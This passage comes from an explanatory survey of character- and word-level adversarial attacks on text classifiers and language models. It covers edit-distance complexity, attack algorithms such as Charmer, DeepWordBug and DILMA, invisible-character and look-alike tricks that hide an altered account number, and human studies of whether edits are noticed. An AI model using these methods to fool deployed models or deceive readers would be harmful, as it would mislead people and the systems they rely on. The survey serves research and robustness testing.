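A better method skips most of those cells too. For each number of edits e from 0 to k, it records how far along each diagonal of the table e edits can reach. One more edit moves to the next cell on the same diagonal or a neighbouring one, and the method can then follow any stretch of matching symbols without using another edit. An index built beforehand finds the end of that stretch in one step. Only 2e + 1 diagonals can be reached with e edits, so the method makes (k + 1)² records, or 16,641 for k = 128. Building the index adds work proportional to n. Checking that an adversarial program is within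 its edit budget therefore takes little longer than reading the two files.

### Is quadratic time the limit?

When the budget is large or there is none, the known exact algorithms still take close to n² steps for two sequences of length n, which improves on the table only by logarithmic factors. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk gave a reason to think that no algorithm could do much better. They proved a conditional lower bound, meaning that a much faster algorithm for edit distance would yield a faster algorithm for another problem that most researchers believed to be hard.

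The other problem, satisfiability, is to find values for N true-or-false variables that make every clause in a formula true, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or y₁". Trying all the possibilities takes 2ᴺ steps. Satisfiability is linked to edit distance through an intermediate problem called Orthogonal Vectors. To convert a formula into this problem, we split the variables into two halves and list the roughly 2^(N/2) settings of each half. We then turn each setting into a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already makes the clause true and 1 if it does not. A setting from the first list and one from the second together satisfy the formula exactly when no entry is 1 in both vectors.

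Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives an example with three clauses: "x₁ or y₁", "not x₁ or y₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives (1, 0, 0), where 1 marks a clause that the assignment leaves unsatisfied. Setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). No clause is marked 1 in both vectors, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula. A further construction encodes the list of vectors for the x variables and the list for the y variables as two strings whose edit distance shows whether such a pair exists. For a formula with N variables, the strings have length n of about 2^(N/2), so an algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps.

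Backurs and Indyk's argument assumed that no such saving is possible, which is known as the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH states that for any fixed saving in the exponent, there is some k for which k-SAT, satisfiability with clauses of up to k variables, does not allow it. SETH is false, because in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a weaker assumption that SETH implies. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than N. By late November there was a simpler refutation, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

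The 2015 theorem remains correct, but the hypothesis it assumes has been refuted, so by itself the theorem gives no reason to think edit distance is hard to compute. The refutation doesn't supply a faster algorithm for edit distance either, and Fortnow points out that, in general, the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true. A substantially faster algorithm for edit distance would still give one for Orthogonal Vectors. The conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly quadratic time was still open in early November 2026, according to Chukhin (2026) in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. A fast algorithm for satisfiability does not provide one for Orthogonal Vectors, because the reduction runs only from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) now bases its lower bounds directly on the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture.

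It is harder to judge how much confidence that conjecture deserves. It has lost its support from SETH, and Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, disproved another assumption that had supported it for vectors of moderate length. Several related conjectures that had stood for years were disproved within the same few weeks. Zhou restores the quadratic barrier under a different assumption, about formulas whose clauses lengthen as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's guarantee does not cover that case because it applies only to fixed clause length. The replacement rules out only deterministic algorithms, and it dates from 2026, so few people have yet tried to break it. The quadratic limit should therefore be regarded as unproven, with weaker evidence for it than a year ago. Some researchers were cautious even before the recent results. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that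 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams rejected the conclusion that a better algorithm was impossible.

Approximate distances can be computed faster than exact ones. *Approximations schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in quasi-strongly subquadratic time* (Mao and Rubinstein, 2026) gets within any chosen percentage of the true distance and is faster than the quadratic table by more than any power of log n. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an approximation that takes almost linear time. An approximation can show that an altered file is well within its edit budget or well over it, but it can't settle borderline cases.

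For adversarial examples, the quadratic limit matters only when the edit budget k grows with the input length n. The faster test takes about n + k² steps, which is far below n² if k stays at 128 while files get longer. If k is 10% of n, k² is a hundredth of n² but still grows quadratically with length. A 1,200-character review then needs fewer than 15,000 records, while a million-byte program needs about ten billion.

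## How do attacks find adversarial examples a few edits away?

Beyond an edit or two from the original, there are too many sequences to try them all, so an attack needs a way to choose among them. Most attacks define a score that measures how close the model is to making an error, then look for edits that bring it closer. They differ in how they choose those edits and how they limit their number.

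### Two ways to state the problem

The attacker can fix a budget and look for the most damaging sequence within it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues state the problem this way for Charmer, their 2024 attack on text classifiers:

maximise L(x′) over all x′ in B_k(x), where L(x′) = max_{c≠y} f_c(x′) − f_y(x′).

Here y is the correct label and f_c(x′) is the model's score for class c, so L is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score for the correct class. If a classifier scores a favourable review 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative", L is −0.8. If an edit changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.55, L rises to 0.1 and the attack has succeeded.

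The alternative is to put distance and confidence into one sum, with no strict limit on either. Fursov and colleagues do this in DILMA, their 2020 attack, which minimises

β(1 − D)² − log(1 − p),

where D is the edit distance from the original, p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, and β sets the importance of distance. The first term is smallest at D = 1, so it discourages both extra edits and leaving the text unchanged. With β = 5, a second edit adds 5 to the sum, which is worthwhile only if the best single edit leaves p above 0.993.

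A budget suits a tester who wants to know whether there is an error within a given number of edits of the original. The weighted sum suits methods that follow gradients, but the tester has to check afterwards how many edits each result took.

### Why the best edits are hard to find

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that choosing the best set of replacements is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple classifiers. An efficient method that always found the best set could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

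Their proof uses one of those problems, subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose each word in a text has a number, each word's only replacement has the number 0, and the attacker wants the total to be as close as possible to the target. Replacing a word then subtracts its number from the total. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and the target is 18, the solution is to replace the words worth 3 and 8, which leaves 5 and 13.

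The same example shows how a greedy search, which always makes the single change that helps most, can fail. The total starts at 29. Removing 13 brings it to 16, which is closer to 18 than any other first removal would bring it. Every further removal would move the total away from 18, so the search stops at 16 and misses the exact solution.

The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes the attacker can replace any number of words. If the attacker is limited to three edits, the number of candidates grows only as a power of the text's length, so the problem is no longer hard in the theorem's sense. It can still be impractical, since checking all the three-edit candidates for a film-review sentence would take two centuries.

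### When a greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search works well when edits have diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity. Let F(S) be the highest score that the attacker can get for a chosen wrong class by replacing words only at the positions in S. F is submodular if

F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)

whenever T contains all of S and i is in neither. In words, allowing a change at position i helps at least as much early in the attack as it does later. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of replacements. This is a guarantee about the score and may not be enough to change the label. If the best attack could raise the wrong class's score from 0.1 to 0.6, greedy search would be sure of reaching only 0.42.

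Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of network. The first is a simplified convolutional network that processes text in non-overlapping windows of a few words. It takes each filter's highest value across the windows and adds these values with non-negative weights. For this network, the proof also requires that the attacker use only replacements that never lower a filter's value. The second is a recurrent network that processes one word at a time, with a single number as its memory and further conditions on its weights. In their experiments, they attacked a recurrent network with 512 memory units, which the theorem does not cover.

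The theorem requires that replacements never lower a filter's value, so it does not cover the many attacks that work by destroying evidence. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and the model relies on the strongest word of praise. Misspelling either word alone changes nothing because the other remains, but misspelling both removes the praise. The second edit helps more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, and a greedy search finds no benefit in making the first.

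Gradients offer a faster way to choose edits if the attacker has access to the model's internals. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, in *HotFlip*, represent each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which symbol it is. Calculus then gives an estimate for every possible replacement at once. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i changes the loss by about

∂L/∂x_{i,b} − ∂L/∂x_{i,a}.

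These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and a new word's vector may be far from the old one's. If the estimates were exact, the attacker could add up the effects of separate replacements, and the best set would be the highest-ranked ones.

Lei and colleagues compared several methods on a convolutional classifier of Yelp reviews, allowing each to replace up to 20% of the words. An attack that used only gradients succeeded on 9.1% of reviews, and a greedy search that queried the model about each replacement succeeded on 45.0%. Their own method used gradients to pick five words at a time, then queried the model about combinations of replacements for them. It succeeded on 55.9% and took about a quarter of the greedy search's time. The classifier randomly switched off some of its units while running, which may explain part of this lead. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could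 hide the effect of changing a single word.

### DeepWordBug: misspell the most important words

DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack by Gao and colleagues, needs only the model's output scores. It first ranks the words by their importance to the model's answer. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it can calculate importance in three ways:

- **Replacement:** the score of the whole sentence minus its score with "favorite" replaced by an unknown word.
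- **Head:** the score of "This is definitely my favorite" minus the score of "This is definitely my".
- **Tail:** the score of "favorite restaurant" minus the score of "restaurant".

A fourth measure is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The attack then misspells words in order of importance. It can substitute, delete or insert a letter, which takes one edit, or swap two neighbouring letters, which takes two. "Team" might become "Texm", "Tem", "Tezam" or "Taem". The attack continues until it has used up its edit budget. The published version never checks whether the label has already changed, so it may make 30 edits to a text when one was enough to change the label. Its results therefore show a model's accuracy at a given budget, but not the fewest edits that would cause an error.

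The choice of letter hardly matters for a model that looks up whole words in a dictionary. There are about eight billion seven-letter strings, and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words, so the model almost always treats a random misspelling as an unknown word. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the types of misspelling, except that swaps did worse because each used two edits from the budget.

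With a limit of 30 edits, DeepWordBug reduced a word-level model's accuracy on AG's News, a collection of news items, from 90.5% to 24.8% when it used the combined score to rank words. The items average 41 words and each misspelling took one edit, so 30 edits could misspell about three-quarters of a typical item. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced accuracy only to 89.3%. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking works, but the gap is surprisingly large, because any two selections of 30 words from a 41-word text share at least 19 words.

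DeepWordBug also worked against a model that reads individual characters and has no dictionary of words. Thirty substitutions, chosen using the replacement score, reduced the model's accuracy on the same dataset from 90.0% to 30.8%.

### Charmer: try every character in the best positions

Charmer also works through queries, but it chooses the characters as carefully as the positions. It repeats four steps:

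1. Add an empty slot before, between and after the characters of the text. Put a space into each position in turn and measure L, or delete the character if it is already a space.
2. Keep the 20 positions that gave the highest values of L.
3. Try every character of the alphabet at each of those positions, and also try leaving the position empty.
4. Keep the altered text with the highest L. Stop if the model now gets it wrong, and otherwise start again from the altered text until the budget runs out.

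The empty slots let one procedure cover all three kinds of edit, as in the count for "hello". After k rounds, the text is at most k edits from the original, but the distance can be smaller because a later round may change the same character again.

For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, one round takes 201 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 71 = 1,420 to try the characters in the top 20. Trying every character in every position would take 14,271 queries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions because keeping more added little to the success rate. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position.

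DeepWordBug ranks the words once, whereas Charmer ranks the positions again after each edit, so it accounts for how earlier edits changed the model's response. Charmer is still greedy and can miss two edits that work only together.

### DILMA: make edit distance smooth

DILMA uses gradients instead of trial and error, using the neural network that Fursov and colleagues trained to estimate edit distance. The network converts each sequence into a vector, then uses both vectors and their absolute difference to estimate the distance between the sequences. The training data contained about two million pairs, some made up of a sequence and a slightly altered copy and others of two unrelated sequences.

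The sequence that DILMA alters passes through a language model, a network that gives a probability for every possible token at each position. One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. The language model reads the original sequence and produces these probabilities.
2. DILMA samples a new sequence from them, using a technique that lets gradients pass through the random choice.
3. The distance network estimates D, and a substitute classifier estimates p.
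4. DILMA calculates the weighted sum and its gradient, then adjusts the language model's last layers to reduce it.

After many rounds, DILMA selects the sequence with the fewest edits among those that fooled the substitute model. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals. In the experiments, the substitute was a convolutional network trained on half of the data, and the target was a recurrent network trained on all of it.

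The learned distance may be more complex than the task requires. The language model produces one token for each token it reads, so the sequence keeps its length and every edit is a replacement. The expected number of replacements is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the token changes. This sum is already smooth. A learned edit distance would be more useful for an attack that also inserted and deleted tokens.

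Fursov and colleagues tested DILMA on four datasets of short texts, two of bank transactions, and one of health-insurance records. The bank models predicted a customer's age group or gender from the types of shop and the amounts spent. The insurance model predicted fraud from drug codes and the cost of each visit. In a dataset of questions that the target model sorted by type, the attack changed "what were the first frozen foods" to "what were the second frozen foods".

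The reported "word error rate" is a count of edited tokens, not a fraction as in speech recognition. On the text datasets, DILMA averaged between 1.53 and 2.62 edits, and a version that draws several samples in each round averaged between 1.32 and 1.97. These numbers are small partly because the texts are short. The news texts averaged 6.6 tokens, so DILMA's 2.10 edits changed almost a third of the tokens on average. HotFlip averaged between 0.96 and 1.29 edits. An average below 1 means that some attempts left the text unchanged, so these averages include failures.

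Fursov and colleagues combine success and distance in one measure, the normalised accuracy drop. Each attempt that changes the label scores 1 divided by the number of edits, each attempt that does not scores 0, and they average these scores. The maximum of 1 means that every attempt changed the label with one edit. The table gives the normalised accuracy drop before and after they retrained the target model on 5,000 adversarial examples.

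| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Health records | Customer age | Customer gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, before | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| HotFlip, after | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| DILMA with sampling, before | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| DILMA with sampling, after | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

HotFlip was the stronger attack at first, but retraining weakened it much more. One reason may be that it often inserted the same few words, such as "fear" and "origin", which a retrained model could learn to ignore.

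The results for customer age are weak evidence of how well either attack works. The measure counts any change of label, even from wrong to right, and the age classifier was right only 46% of the time before any attack. Sampling from the language model without any optimisation scored 0.85, higher than both attacks. Fursov and colleagues attribute this to the poor classifier.

### Charmer against earlier attacks

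Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with earlier attacks on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They allowed Charmer up to 10 edits on SST-2 and up to 20 on the longer AG-News texts, and ran the other attacks with their default settings. The distances are in character edits, averaged over successful attacks.

| | SST-2: success | SST-2: distance | AG-News: success | AG-News: distance |
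|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 98.51% | 3.68 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 95.86% | 4.85 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 90.02% | 6.25 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 60.51% | 11.75 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 50.85% | 19.79 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 78.98% | 53.18 |

The 2019 attack by Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly makes the best single-character change until the model fails. TextFooler replaces whole words with words of similar meaning.

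Charmer had the highest success rate and the shortest distance on both datasets. Its comparison with TextFooler is less direct than it looks in the table, because TextFooler, unlike Charmer, does not limit character edits. Changing "awfully" to "terribly" takes six character edits, so 17 edits could amount to about three replaced words. Charmer's advantage over DeepWordBug is more informative, since both attacks edit characters. Charmer was slower, however, averaging 1.27 seconds per SST-2 sentence against DeepWordBug's 0.22.

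Charmer was also effective on Llama 2-Chat, a larger language model from 2023. Its fast version succeeded on 95.47% of SST-2 sentences, averaging 2.55 edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.79%, averaging 20.91. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence about the attacks than about current models.

### What the distances show

Charmer's greedy search can miss a better edit, so the distance it finds for a text is only an upper bound on k*, the smallest number of edits that can make the model fail. On SST-2, Charmer succeeded on every sentence that BERT had classified correctly. The average k* for those sentences is therefore between 1 and 1.47.

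A failed attack gives no such bound. In terms of Charmer's formula, a certificate has to prove that L is below zero throughout the edit ball, the condition set out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025).

Average edit counts over successful attacks are misleading when success rates differ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested the attacks on QNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues averaged 1.57 edits but succeeded on only 17.70% of the texts, probably the easiest ones. Charmer averaged 1.94 edits and succeeded on 97.68%, so its average includes harder texts on which the older attack failed.

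The published figures show that Charmer is stronger than the older attack with a budget of two edits. Charmer's successes took 1.94 edits on average, and each took at least one. If a share s of them took three or more, the average would be at least 1 + 2s, so s is at most 47%. At least 53% of its successes therefore took one or two edits, and these cover more than half of all the texts. The older attack succeeded on fewer than a fifth of the texts with any number of edits.

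The same effect appears between the two versions of Charmer. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Charmer-Fast averaged 1.36 edits with 89.55% success, and the full version averaged 1.55 edits with 97.01% success. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the fast version's average is lower because it failed on hard examples. If the full version broke every text that the fast version broke, using the same number of edits on each, then the additional texts it broke took an average of 3.8 edits.

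The normalised accuracy drop avoids this problem by counting failures as zero. On QNLI, Charmer would score at least 0.50 and the older attack at most 0.18. But a score of 0.50 could mean that one edit fooled the model on half the texts, or that two edits fooled it on all of them. Reporting the success rate at each edit budget would distinguish these cases.

### Attacks since 2025

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used Charmer to attack CLIP, a model that matches text with images and can also classify text. One version of CLIP classified 74.4% of AG-News texts correctly without an attack and 44.7% when Charmer could make one edit. Its accuracy was close to zero when Charmer could make four. These percentages include every text, whether or not the attack succeeded.

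They also developed a faster attack for training. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there, so the number of queries no longer depends on the length of the text. Attacking 128 sentences took about 3 seconds, compared with 118 for Charmer.

The robot attack by Puthumanaillam and colleagues discards any altered command that exceeds a strict budget, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum that includes a penalty for edit distance. The main part of the sum compares the robot's movements with those it would make if given the attacker's intended command openly. The attack tries the best candidates on the robot, adds what the robot's camera recorded to the data used for ranking, and repeats the search. Once a command works, the attack removes unnecessary changes one at a time, which brings the upper bound closer to k*.

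Across nine robot-control models in simulation, this attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of the episodes where the robot could carry out both the original task and the attacker's task when told to do so directly. The model with the lowest attack success rate also required the most edits. In a separate test, a tighter limit on the number of tokens changed slowed the search by increasing the number of queries needed to find a command that worked.

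Some recent attacks limit queries instead of edits. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes an attack that sees only the model's chosen label, not its scores, and may make at most 100 queries. When Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 classified Yahoo questions without task-specific training, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time and changed 1.1% of the words. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, it changed 1.0% of the words but succeeded only 9.7% of the time. The two models would look about equally vulnerable if compared only by the share of words changed.

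*LBA* (2026) presents another label-only attack and tests it with different query limits on short film reviews and longer Yelp reviews. With more queries, the attack changed less of the text and kept it more similar to the original. A reported distance therefore depends on the query limit as well as the model, so a comparison between models is fair only if the attacker has the same number of queries for each.

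Older attacks are still in use. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used DeepWordBug and TextFooler, among others, against language models that review scientific papers. Attacks that replaced words, such as TextFooler, changed about 7% to 14% of the characters in the sentences they altered. The share for a whole paper would be lower if the attack left some sentences unchanged.

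## Do people notice an attack that makes few edits?

People often notice an attack that makes few edits. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to read short reviews, some of which an attack had altered by replacing words. The readers thought a computer had tampered with 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the unaltered ones. An attack can also make many edits without being noticed. For example, an attacker can add a thousand invisible characters to a title.

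### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Researchers who call an attack on text imperceptible may mean that readers can't see the change, that the meaning stays the same, or that the text arouses no suspicion. Each claim needs a different test. Testers can check whether a change is visible by showing people both versions side by side. They can check the meaning by asking people whether the two versions mean the same thing, or by having separate groups label each one. A test for suspicion should show people only the altered text, since that is all most targets of a real attack would see.

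If two photographs look identical, they show the same thing and neither looks more suspicious than the other. Most edits to a text are visible to anyone who compares the two versions, so a tester has to check separately whether the edits changed the meaning and whether the edited text looks suspicious.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists meaning, grammar, edit distance and lack of suspicion as separate requirements. It illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" edits only one word and leaves natural English, but it changes the meaning. Opening the line with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but a reader might suspect that Shakespeare didn't write it. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical but still easy to understand.

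The properties an adversarial example needs depend on the attacker's goal. A phishing email has to keep its meaning and look genuine. In another example from Morris and colleagues, a pirated PDF only has to keep its meaning, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't mind. The setting also matters, since a sentence that nobody would question in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

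### A few edits can change the meaning

Changing "He likes cats" to "He is fond of cats" takes three word edits and keeps the meaning, whereas changing it to "He hates cats" takes only one and reverses the meaning. A sentiment classifier whose label never changes after a one-word edit must therefore mislabel either "He likes cats" or "He hates cats".

This kind of change counts as a success in published attacks. Morris and colleagues give examples from TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with others of similar meaning. It changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which switched BERT's answer from negative to positive. In another review, it changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT's answer went from positive to negative, and a reader might well judge the altered review negative too.

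More recent attacks have the same problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with words that a language model considers likely in that position. Human judges decided that 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. A word that fits the context can easily be the opposite of the one it replaces. The judged texts were probably harder cases than usual, because 96% of them came from attacks on a model already trained on adversarial examples.

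### Tightening an attack to match human judgement

Morris and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success depends on changes that readers would reject. Ten people judged each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues require.

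Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. The original accepts a replacement word if the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors is at least 0.5. They raised this threshold to 0.9 based on people's ratings of word pairs, and required a similarity of 0.98 between sentence vectors based on ratings of whole passages. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error according to LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. They did not limit the number of edits any further.

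| | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Single sentences from film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original attack | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original attack | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

On two further datasets, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, the success rate fell from about 95% to 7% on one and 15% on the other. The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the stricter attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset, whereas removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

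The number of changed words fell much less than the success rate. On the single sentences, which average 20 words, successful attacks changed 18.9% of the words (about four) before the tightening and 11.1% (about two) after it. The choice of replacement words, which a word-level edit distance ignores, ruled out most of the original attacks.

Some attacks passed every check. One added an "s" to "film" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The one-character edit keeps the meaning and could pass for a typo.

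Morris and colleagues also mixed altered and original sentences and asked people which were real. People judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals to be altered, so they were right 69.2% of the time overall. With the stricter attack they were right 58.8% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The ratings of meaning are less precise than the averages suggest. When ten people rated the same pair of texts, only about five chose the most common of the five answers. The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even if they differ in meaning. A small edit distance can therefore inflate a similarity rating meant to check whether the meaning survived.

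### What readers notice about replaced words

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Participants first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been replaced, and tried to pick them out. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

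Participants correctly labeled 89% of the unaltered texts but only 72% of the altered ones. In the altered texts that made them suspicious, they found 45% of the replaced words. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%.

Attacks that were better at preserving a text's label were not always better at avoiding suspicion. Participants correctly labelled 87.5% of the texts from an attack called IGA, nearly the same share as for unaltered text, but suspected 59.1% of them. They suspected fewer of the texts from another attack, BAE (50.6%), but correctly labelled only 55.4%, little better than guessing between two labels.

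Dyrmishi and colleagues studied texts with up to 40% of their words replaced. Texts with more replacements aroused more suspicion and were less clear in meaning, but the number of replacements had no detectable effect on whether participants gave the correct label. A tighter limit on replacements should make these attacks less conspicuous, but may not make them better at preserving the label.

The paper's results on grammar look odd. Readers reportedly saw errors more often in texts they took to be human than in texts they suspected. CLARE had the highest error rate of the attacks when people read the altered text alone but the lowest when they compared it with the original, and BERTAttack had the reverse. A mistake in coding the answers would explain all of this. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that the reader found no errors, but the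 paper appears to count it as an error. If so, people suspected 73% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 45% of those they considered grammatical, as one would expect.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that misspell words, arguing that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. But a reader may notice a typo without suspecting an attack, because people make typos too. Morris and colleagues think that a text with only a few misspellings may escape suspicion. Both teams tested only replaced words, so we can't tell from their percentages how many character edits a reader would tolerate.

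Newer word-level attacks don't seem to produce much more natural text. *LBA* used the language model GPT-4o instead of human judges. GPT-4o rated 38% of LBA's altered film reviews as fluent, and 28% to 34% of those from four competing attacks. A language model's ratings are only a rough guide to what a person would notice, but the low figures are consistent with the human studies.

### Many edits that nobody sees

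Morris and colleagues wrote that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. This is true of texts that differ on the page, but texts that differ only in the characters a computer stores can look identical. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) put 1,000 invisible characters in the title of their paper, *Bad Characters*. The title looks normal, although it is 1,000 character edits away from the version without them.

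They call a change imperceptible if the displayed text stays the same, or changes too subtly for an average reader to notice. They describe four ways to achieve this:

- inserting characters that take up no space on the screen, such as the zero-width space;
- replacing letters with look-alikes, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one;
- inserting control characters that change the order in which text appears;
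- inserting extra characters, each followed by a backspace that removes it from view.

The third method can hide an important change. In one example, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored text contains a control character followed by "4321". The two versions look identical but are four character edits apart. A translation program that read the characters in their stored order produced a French sentence about account 4321.

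Boucher and colleagues set budgets of up to five manipulations in most of their experiments, but one manipulation can involve several edits. Each of their reorderings inserts ten characters, so five add fifty. They point out that an attacker could raise the budget indefinitely without any visible effect. A limit on edit distance would stop such an attacker from making many changes, but it wouldn't make the permitted changes harder to see.

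Invisible and look-alike characters also work outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that they survived delivery by SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. An earlier study of look-alike characters, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), found that the substitutions affected people "only mildly or not at all" but made language-processing models much less accurate.

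The disguise depends on how a device displays text. If a font lacks a rare character, the device usually shows a box or question mark instead, and a font's designer can give an "invisible" character a visible symbol. Backspaces are hard to use because most programs don't copy deleted text, so the attacker has to send the stored characters directly to the model.

Counting edits in the displayed text would bring the measure closer to what readers see. Boucher and colleagues tested a defence that recovers the displayed text by turning the input into an image and reading it with character-recognition software. It stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation model's score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text. As with Unicode conversion, counting edits after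 this step makes sense only if the model also reads the converted text.

A paraphrase can also involve many edits without arousing suspicion. Its changes are obvious beside the original, but a reader who never sees the original can judge only whether the text reads naturally. One attack in *Breaking the Reviewer* rewrites sentences from scientific papers in another style and is meant to preserve their meaning and go unnoticed. Boucher and colleagues object that people often find paraphrases odd. A clumsy paraphrase would arouse suspicion, but a natural one such as "He is fond of cats" would not.

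### The same dispute over images

Image researchers have had the same argument about norms. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter asked in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) whether the difference between two images must have a small norm for them to look alike, and whether a small norm is enough. Earlier work had already shown that a small norm is not necessary. Slightly shifting or rotating a small photograph can change at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values, although people still see the same dog or horse.

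Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is sufficient by having 399 people label images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people too. Both kinds of alteration stayed within similar limits. The table shows the share of labels that matched the original image.

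| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: about 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: distance of 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most relevant to text, because L0 counts changed positions as Hamming distance does. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. People then saw a different digit almost every time and felt nearly as sure of their answers as people who saw unaltered images.

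These results concern the label, so they don't show whether people noticed the changes. Someone can recognise a 7 and still see stray dots around it. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that other situations, such as a security guard looking for disguises, would need a different test.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same L∞ limit, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The researchers told participants that half of the images were altered, though all of them were. Since everyone had to pick half, the four rates had to average 50%. The rates can be used to compare how visible the attacks are under the same limit, but not to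 estimate how many altered images people would notice in ordinary use. *SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for testing image attacks, avoids this forced choice by asking people to rate how modified each image looks.

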